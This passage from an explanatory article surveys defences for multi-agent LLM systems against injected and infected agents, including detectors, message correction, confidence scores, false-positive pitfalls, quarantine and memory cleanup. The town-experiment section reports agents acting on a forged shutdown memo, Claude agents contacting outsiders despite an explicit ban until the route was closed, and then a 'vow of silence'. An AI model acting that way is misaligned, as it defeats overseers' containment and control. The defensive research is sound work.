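The researchers trained the network on discussions in which they had chosen the attackers, so they knew which agents were malicious. They measured attack success as the share of agents that gave wrong or harmful answers. In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions, three rounds of discussion raised that share from 29% to 46% without a defence, but it ended at 28% with G-Safeguard. The defence stopped wrong answers from spreading but didn't correct those that were wrong from the start. It worked best against attacks that came through a tool, where it cut the final share from 37% to 3%. With GPT-4o agents on mathematics problems, it made almost no difference (11% without it, 10% with it), because discussion hadn't spread the wrong answers.

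### Attackers and the agents they persuade

Cutting off an attacker doesn't correct the agents that have already accepted its false information. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2026) calls an honest agent *infected* if it started with the right answer and now gives the wrong one. In the paper's tests, attack success was 11% higher in memory attacks and 30% higher in tool attacks when the defence dealt only with attackers than when it also dealt with infected agents. At the purchasing firm, removing B may therefore come too late if the coordinating agent has already accepted the report about the certificate.

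INFA-Guard uses the pattern of spread to find both attackers and the agents they infect. Its graph network takes as input an agent's latest message, the change since the previous round, and the average of all its messages. The change matters because an infected agent starts out benign and turns harmful during the discussion. The network then estimates each agent's probability of being an attacker and its probability of being infected.

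INFA-Guard also checks whether an infected agent could have caught the false claim from a neighbour. If it marks an agent as infected but none of that agent's neighbours as infected or malicious, then either the verdict is a false alarm or the detector has missed a bad neighbour. The system drops the verdict if the agent is more than two links from any known attacker and its infection score isn't rising. Otherwise it flags the most suspicious neighbour.

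INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker, and uses a language model to rewrite the infected agents' replies. The table shows the percentage of agents that behaved wrongly after three rounds in random topologies.

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini: no defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | Qwen3-235B: no defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
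| Prompt injection, common-sense questions | 59.3 | 31.7 | 23.3 | 79.3 | 26.3 | 13.4 |
| Prompt injection, general knowledge | 41.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 | 58.3 | 22.7 | 20.0 |
| Prompt injection, mathematics | 18.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 11.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Through a tool | 67.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Through memory | 38.3 | 18.0 | 6.1 | 44.0 | 13.3 | 8.7 |

INFA-Guard never did worse than G-Safeguard, and it was clearly better against tool and memory attacks. It also worked in larger networks without retraining. With 50 agents, the attack success rate was 9.2% after three rounds, compared with 17.3% without a defence.

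Zhou and colleagues report neither the accuracy of an attack-free network nor how often INFA-Guard wrongly flags honest agents, so we can tell little from these results about how much the defence harms a network when nobody is attacking. They acknowledge that INFA-Guard needs labelled examples of attacks and has to monitor at least one round before it can act, and an order for 200 chairs might go out in that round.

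The replacement step would also be dangerous in the purchasing network, because it copies everything about the chosen agent, including its role, memory and tools. That works when all the agents are answering the same question. But if the payment agent looked least suspicious, INFA-Guard would replace quote agent B with a second agent that can transfer money.

### Correcting messages with STAR and ARGUS

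A false report may contain useful facts, so another approach is to correct the message and leave the agent in place. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR, a system that checks every reply sentence by sentence. A language model marks each sentence as true or false, gives its confidence from 0 to 1, and writes a correction for each one it marks false. An agent's suspicion score is the sum of the confidences for the sentences marked false. If the score exceeds 0.3, STAR adds the corrections to the agent's reply before the other agents read it, and leaves the agent out of the final vote.

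ARGUS, a 2025 system by other researchers, also corrects messages, but it treats each reply as a whole and reasons about the goal of the discussion. Luo and colleagues tested both systems and G-Safeguard on groups of five agents, two of them malicious. The malicious agents read each other's replies, endorsing an ally's argument if it was strong and offering a new one if it was weak. Without a defence, this cooperation reduced the share of correct group answers from 36% to 30%.

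The table gives averages over three question sets and three models (Qwen-Plus, GPT-5-Nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo). An attack counts as successful here if the whole group chose the particular wrong answer the attackers wanted.

| Defence | Right answers | Attack success | Tokens used, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 67% | 1 |
| ARGUS | 48% | 48% | 7.7 times |
| G-Safeguard | 59% | 34% | Not reported |
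| STAR | 70% | 19% | 2.0 times |

Most of the improvement came from the corrections. Groups were right 63% of the time with corrections but no exclusion from the vote, compared with 42% with exclusion but no corrections.

STAR depends on a checker that can recognise a false sentence. STAR had the most trouble with logic puzzles, where groups of GPT-5-Nano agents were right 41% of the time with STAR and 52% with G-Safeguard. A checker that knows the answer to a general-knowledge question could answer it without the group. To check a claim about a chair's certificate, STAR would need access to the issuer's records. Luo and colleagues plan to add outside knowledge in future work.

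Luo and colleagues report that STAR caught more than 70% of the malicious agents in every setting, but this figure leaves out false accusations. The threshold of 0.3 makes false accusations easy, because a single sentence can exceed it even if the checker is only 40% confident that the sentence is false. Each defence could also accuse up to three agents per round, so in a group with two malicious agents, a third accusation was always against an honest one. They don't report accuracy without an attack either, so it is unclear how much the corrections would disturb an ordinary discussion.

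### When a lie resembles an honest message

Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) found in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* that detectors based on text embeddings fail when malicious messages resemble honest ones. Their remedy measures the model's confidence as it generates text.

Before it writes each token, a language model gives every possible token a probability p. The *entropy* of those probabilities measures the model's uncertainty:

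H = −Σ p log p

H is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms) when two tokens are equally likely, and about 0.06 when one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%. The defence averages the highest entropies in a message and converts the result into a confidence score. It can then block messages with low scores, or attach the score to each message and instruct the receiving agents to discount uncertain ones.

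Zhang and colleagues tested this with three models on three question sets. They also tested G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN, a detector that tracks embeddings over several rounds. The table shows the average accuracy across the nine combinations.

| Defence | No attack | Malicious messages that resemble honest ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 63.5% |
| G-Safeguard | 79.8% | 64.2% |
| GUARDIAN | 79.7% | 59.2% |
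| Confidence scores | 81.2% | 74.5% |

The two embedding detectors reduced accuracy only slightly on average when there was no attack, but they didn't help much under attack. On one set of reasoning problems with Llama 3.1 8B, both lowered accuracy under attack, from 38% without a defence to 23% with G-Safeguard and 20% with GUARDIAN. This could happen if the detectors removed honest messages and left the attacker's in place.

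Confidence scores are only useful early in a discussion. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the scores separated malicious agents from honest ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is presumably no better than guessing. Separation fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.55 in the third, as honest agents began to repeat the attacker's content. When the defence blocked doubtful messages from the start, separation was still 0.75 in the third round. The scores also stayed useful for less time in well-connected networks, lasting three rounds in a chain but only one in a complete network.

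The firm would have trouble using this method on agents it doesn't run, because the method needs the model's own probabilities, which an outside supplier could withhold or invent. Confidence is also a poor guide when an honest agent copies a false statement from a web page, since the agent may be sure of what the page says. A careful agent that admits it hasn't checked the certificate might get a lower score.

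### Most of the agents a detector flags may be honest

Suppose one agent in 100 on a large marketplace is malicious. A detector catches 95% of malicious agents and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Among 10,000 agents, it produces these results:

| | Agents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 590 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged agents (about 16%) are malicious. If the marketplace expelled every flagged agent, it would remove about five honest agents for each malicious one.

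The same detector looks much better in a typical experiment. If two out of five agents are malicious, as in Luo and colleagues' tests, about 93% of the agents it flags are malicious. The marketplace therefore can't use a success rate from such a group to estimate how many of its own flagged agents will be malicious.

Repeated checks make the problem worse. If the detector runs after every round and its mistakes are independent, an honest agent has a 40% chance of being falsely flagged at least once in ten rounds.

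A second check on the flagged agents helps a great deal if it uses different evidence. If it had the same error rates as the first check and its mistakes were independent, about 90 malicious agents and 25 honest ones would remain flagged, so 78% of them would be malicious. Two detectors that use the same embeddings would probably make many of the same mistakes. For a suspicious report about a certificate, calling the issuer is a better second check than using another language model.

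### Getting an honest agent removed

An attacker can use a detector against the agents it was meant to protect. Quote agent B could accuse the compliance agent of leaking data, as agents on Microsoft's platform accused one of their peers. B could also feed a false claim to quote agent A so that the detector flags A for repeating it. If B has persuaded every agent except the compliance agent, a detector that searches for outliers may flag the compliance agent for disagreeing with the group, even though it is the only one that has called the issuer.

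Expelling a single honest agent can leave a network with more malicious agents than it can tolerate. Under the 3B + 1 bound, a complete network of seven agents can tolerate two malicious ones. If an attacker controls two and gets an honest agent expelled, the remaining six can tolerate only one. In the purchasing network, each removal also leaves a task with no agent to do it. Without the compliance agent, the firm must either stop buying or buy without checks.

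AgentXposed, one of the defences that Zhou and colleagues used for comparison, may have done harm by expelling good agents. It questions agents to uncover hidden intentions, and one version expels the suspects. With GPT-4o-mini on mathematics problems, 36% of agents behaved wrongly under that version, compared with 18% under no defence. A version that tried to guide suspects back to their task did better, at 27%. Wrongful expulsions would explain the difference, but Zhou and colleagues don't report which agents AgentXposed expelled.

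The firm can make framing harder by checking an accusation before punishing the accused agent. If B accuses A of inventing a price, ordinary software can compare A's report with the supplier's signed offer. Meanwhile, the system can hold A's messages for review, which does less harm than expulsion if A is honest. The trust weights that Abedini and colleagues tested are also milder than expulsion, although an attacker gains trust by behaving well during the tests.

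### Eight simulated towns

Even a correct warning may not change what agents do. In an experiment that the press reported in early October 2026, the American company Emergence AI built eight virtual towns with ten agents each. According to Inc. Russia, seven of the towns each ran on a single model (Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Mistral Medium 3.5 or Qwen 3.7 Max). The eighth town mixed several models. The agents earned a digital currency, built tools, kept long-term memories and voted. They could amend their town's constitution if 70% of the living agents agreed.

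Most towns ran for 16 days. The mixed town ran for 21 days, and the Grok town ended on day four, after all its agents had run out of energy. The experiment used more than 850,000 model calls.

The first attack took place between days four and seven. Agents received a message from an unknown sender with a link to a malicious page, then a similar message that seemed to come from another resident. In the last wave, the message itself contained the malicious instructions, so the agents no longer had to open a link.

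Agents in all seven surviving towns recognised the threat and warned the others, but some kept interacting with the malicious content, and a few saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried to open the malicious address again about 46 hours after the attack had ended. Techno-Science's *Ces agents IA repèrent le piège… puis tombent quand même dedans* (2026) points out that someone checking straight after the attack could have concluded that the problem was over.

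On day ten, the researchers showed every agent a forged memo from the town's administrator. It said that people were preparing a law that would shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world. In every town, some agents acted on the memo before it had been checked. The Gemini town passed an act to preserve its heritage within 78 minutes, and over the next five days it approved several constitutional amendments, including one that abolished the central bank. A few agents in the DeepSeek town investigated and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. The Claude town took two days to publish a correction, and by then its agents had based other ideas on the invented threat.

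In a third test, the researchers exposed some agents' private memories to others. Techno-Science reports that none of the eight towns resisted all three attacks, though the Grok town was hardly a fair test because it ended as the attacks began.

The Claude agents also caused a containment problem that no attacker had planned. While studying their town's economy, they decided they needed to contact people outside the simulation. They divided up the work, set up public channels and received replies from four real people. They kept pursuing this goal through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their system prompt, and stopped only when the researchers closed the route to the outside. The agents then took a collective "vow of silence", and their messages to each other fell by about 81%.

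The press accounts describe one town per model with no repeated runs, so they can't show that one model is safer than another. They also omit how many agents followed the malicious instructions after warning about them, and the 46-hour return is a single case. The researchers had designed the towns to expose weaknesses. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to count a warning as a defence. If an agent reports a malicious address, ordinary software should block that address for every agent, including the one that reported it.

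### Stopping the spread

Even before anyone has identified the attacker, a network can limit how far a message travels. With a *hop limit*, each message carries a counter. The software reduces the counter every time an agent passes the message on, and discards the message when the counter reaches zero. This would have ended the relay game on Microsoft's platform after a few steps.

A hop limit would not protect the purchasing network, which is a star. An honest quote needs four hops to go from quote agent B to the hub, the compliance agent, back to the hub and on to the payment agent. A malicious instruction from B can reach every agent in two, so any limit that allows the quote also allows the instruction. Hop limits are more useful in large networks, but only if the counter carries over when an agent writes a new message based on an old one. Otherwise, the request that the intermediary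 wrote in the onboarding trick would have started with a full count.

A *rate limit* caps how many messages an agent can send in a given time. If an infected agent contacts five others before anyone cuts it off, and 40% of its attempts succeed, it infects two on average. Limiting it to two contacts in that time reduces the average to 0.8, so the outbreak tends to die out. But if nobody cuts the agent off, it eventually reaches all five, and the limit only delays the outbreak.

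The firm should therefore combine rate limits with *quarantine*, which cuts off a suspected agent while someone investigates. As well as blocking the agent's messages, the firm should suspend its permission to write to the supplier file and use its tools, since it could otherwise keep doing harm that way. Before changing anything, the firm should save the agent's memory and logs, because they may show where the attack came from and which other agents received the agent's messages.

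### Cleaning memory and undoing actions

Restarting a quarantined agent clears its context but not its stored memory. *Bad Memory* (2026), which tested two agent systems with four models, reports that a model could refuse a malicious instruction and still leave it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model might follow it. Some agents deleted the instruction or added security rules, but others moved it to a more trusted location, so an agent's own clean-up can make the problem worse. Poisoned entries are also common once an attack gets through. In the tests in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), agents stored the malicious text in 98% of cases on average, and it later took effect in 60%.

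A safer method is to restore memory from a copy that ordinary software saved before the attack. To choose the copy, the firm needs to know when the bad entry arrived. If quote agent A saved the false certificate claim three weeks ago, restoring a copy from the day before removes the claim, along with three weeks of accurate notes about late deliveries. If the firm has a log of each agent's inputs, it can put back the entries that could not have come from the false page, and check the rest by hand or do without them.

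Before the agents start work again, the firm has to clean every store that could contain the claim or a conclusion drawn from it. If it restores the supplier file but doesn't clean the coordinating agent's private notes, the claim may return to the file on the next order. The firm should also block the page that started the problem and replace any keys the compromised agent could have used.

Besides storing the false claim in memory, the agents may have acted on it. For each action since the bad entry arrived, the firm has to find out whether the claim influenced it and whether anyone can reverse it. The firm may be able to cancel the order for the 130-euro chairs, but it can't make a rival forget a confidential quote. Agents outside the firm that heard the claim also need a correction, although what happened in the DeepSeek town suggests that some will keep repeating the false claim.

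Before reconnecting the agents, the firm can rerun the old request for 200 chairs with the payment tool switched off. If the coordinating agent still rejects the cheaper supplier, some trace of the claim has survived. If it chooses correctly, the firm has some evidence that the clean-up worked. The firm should still keep the malicious page blocked and watch the logs for longer than a day or two, because the agent in Emergence AI's experiment waited almost two days before it went back.
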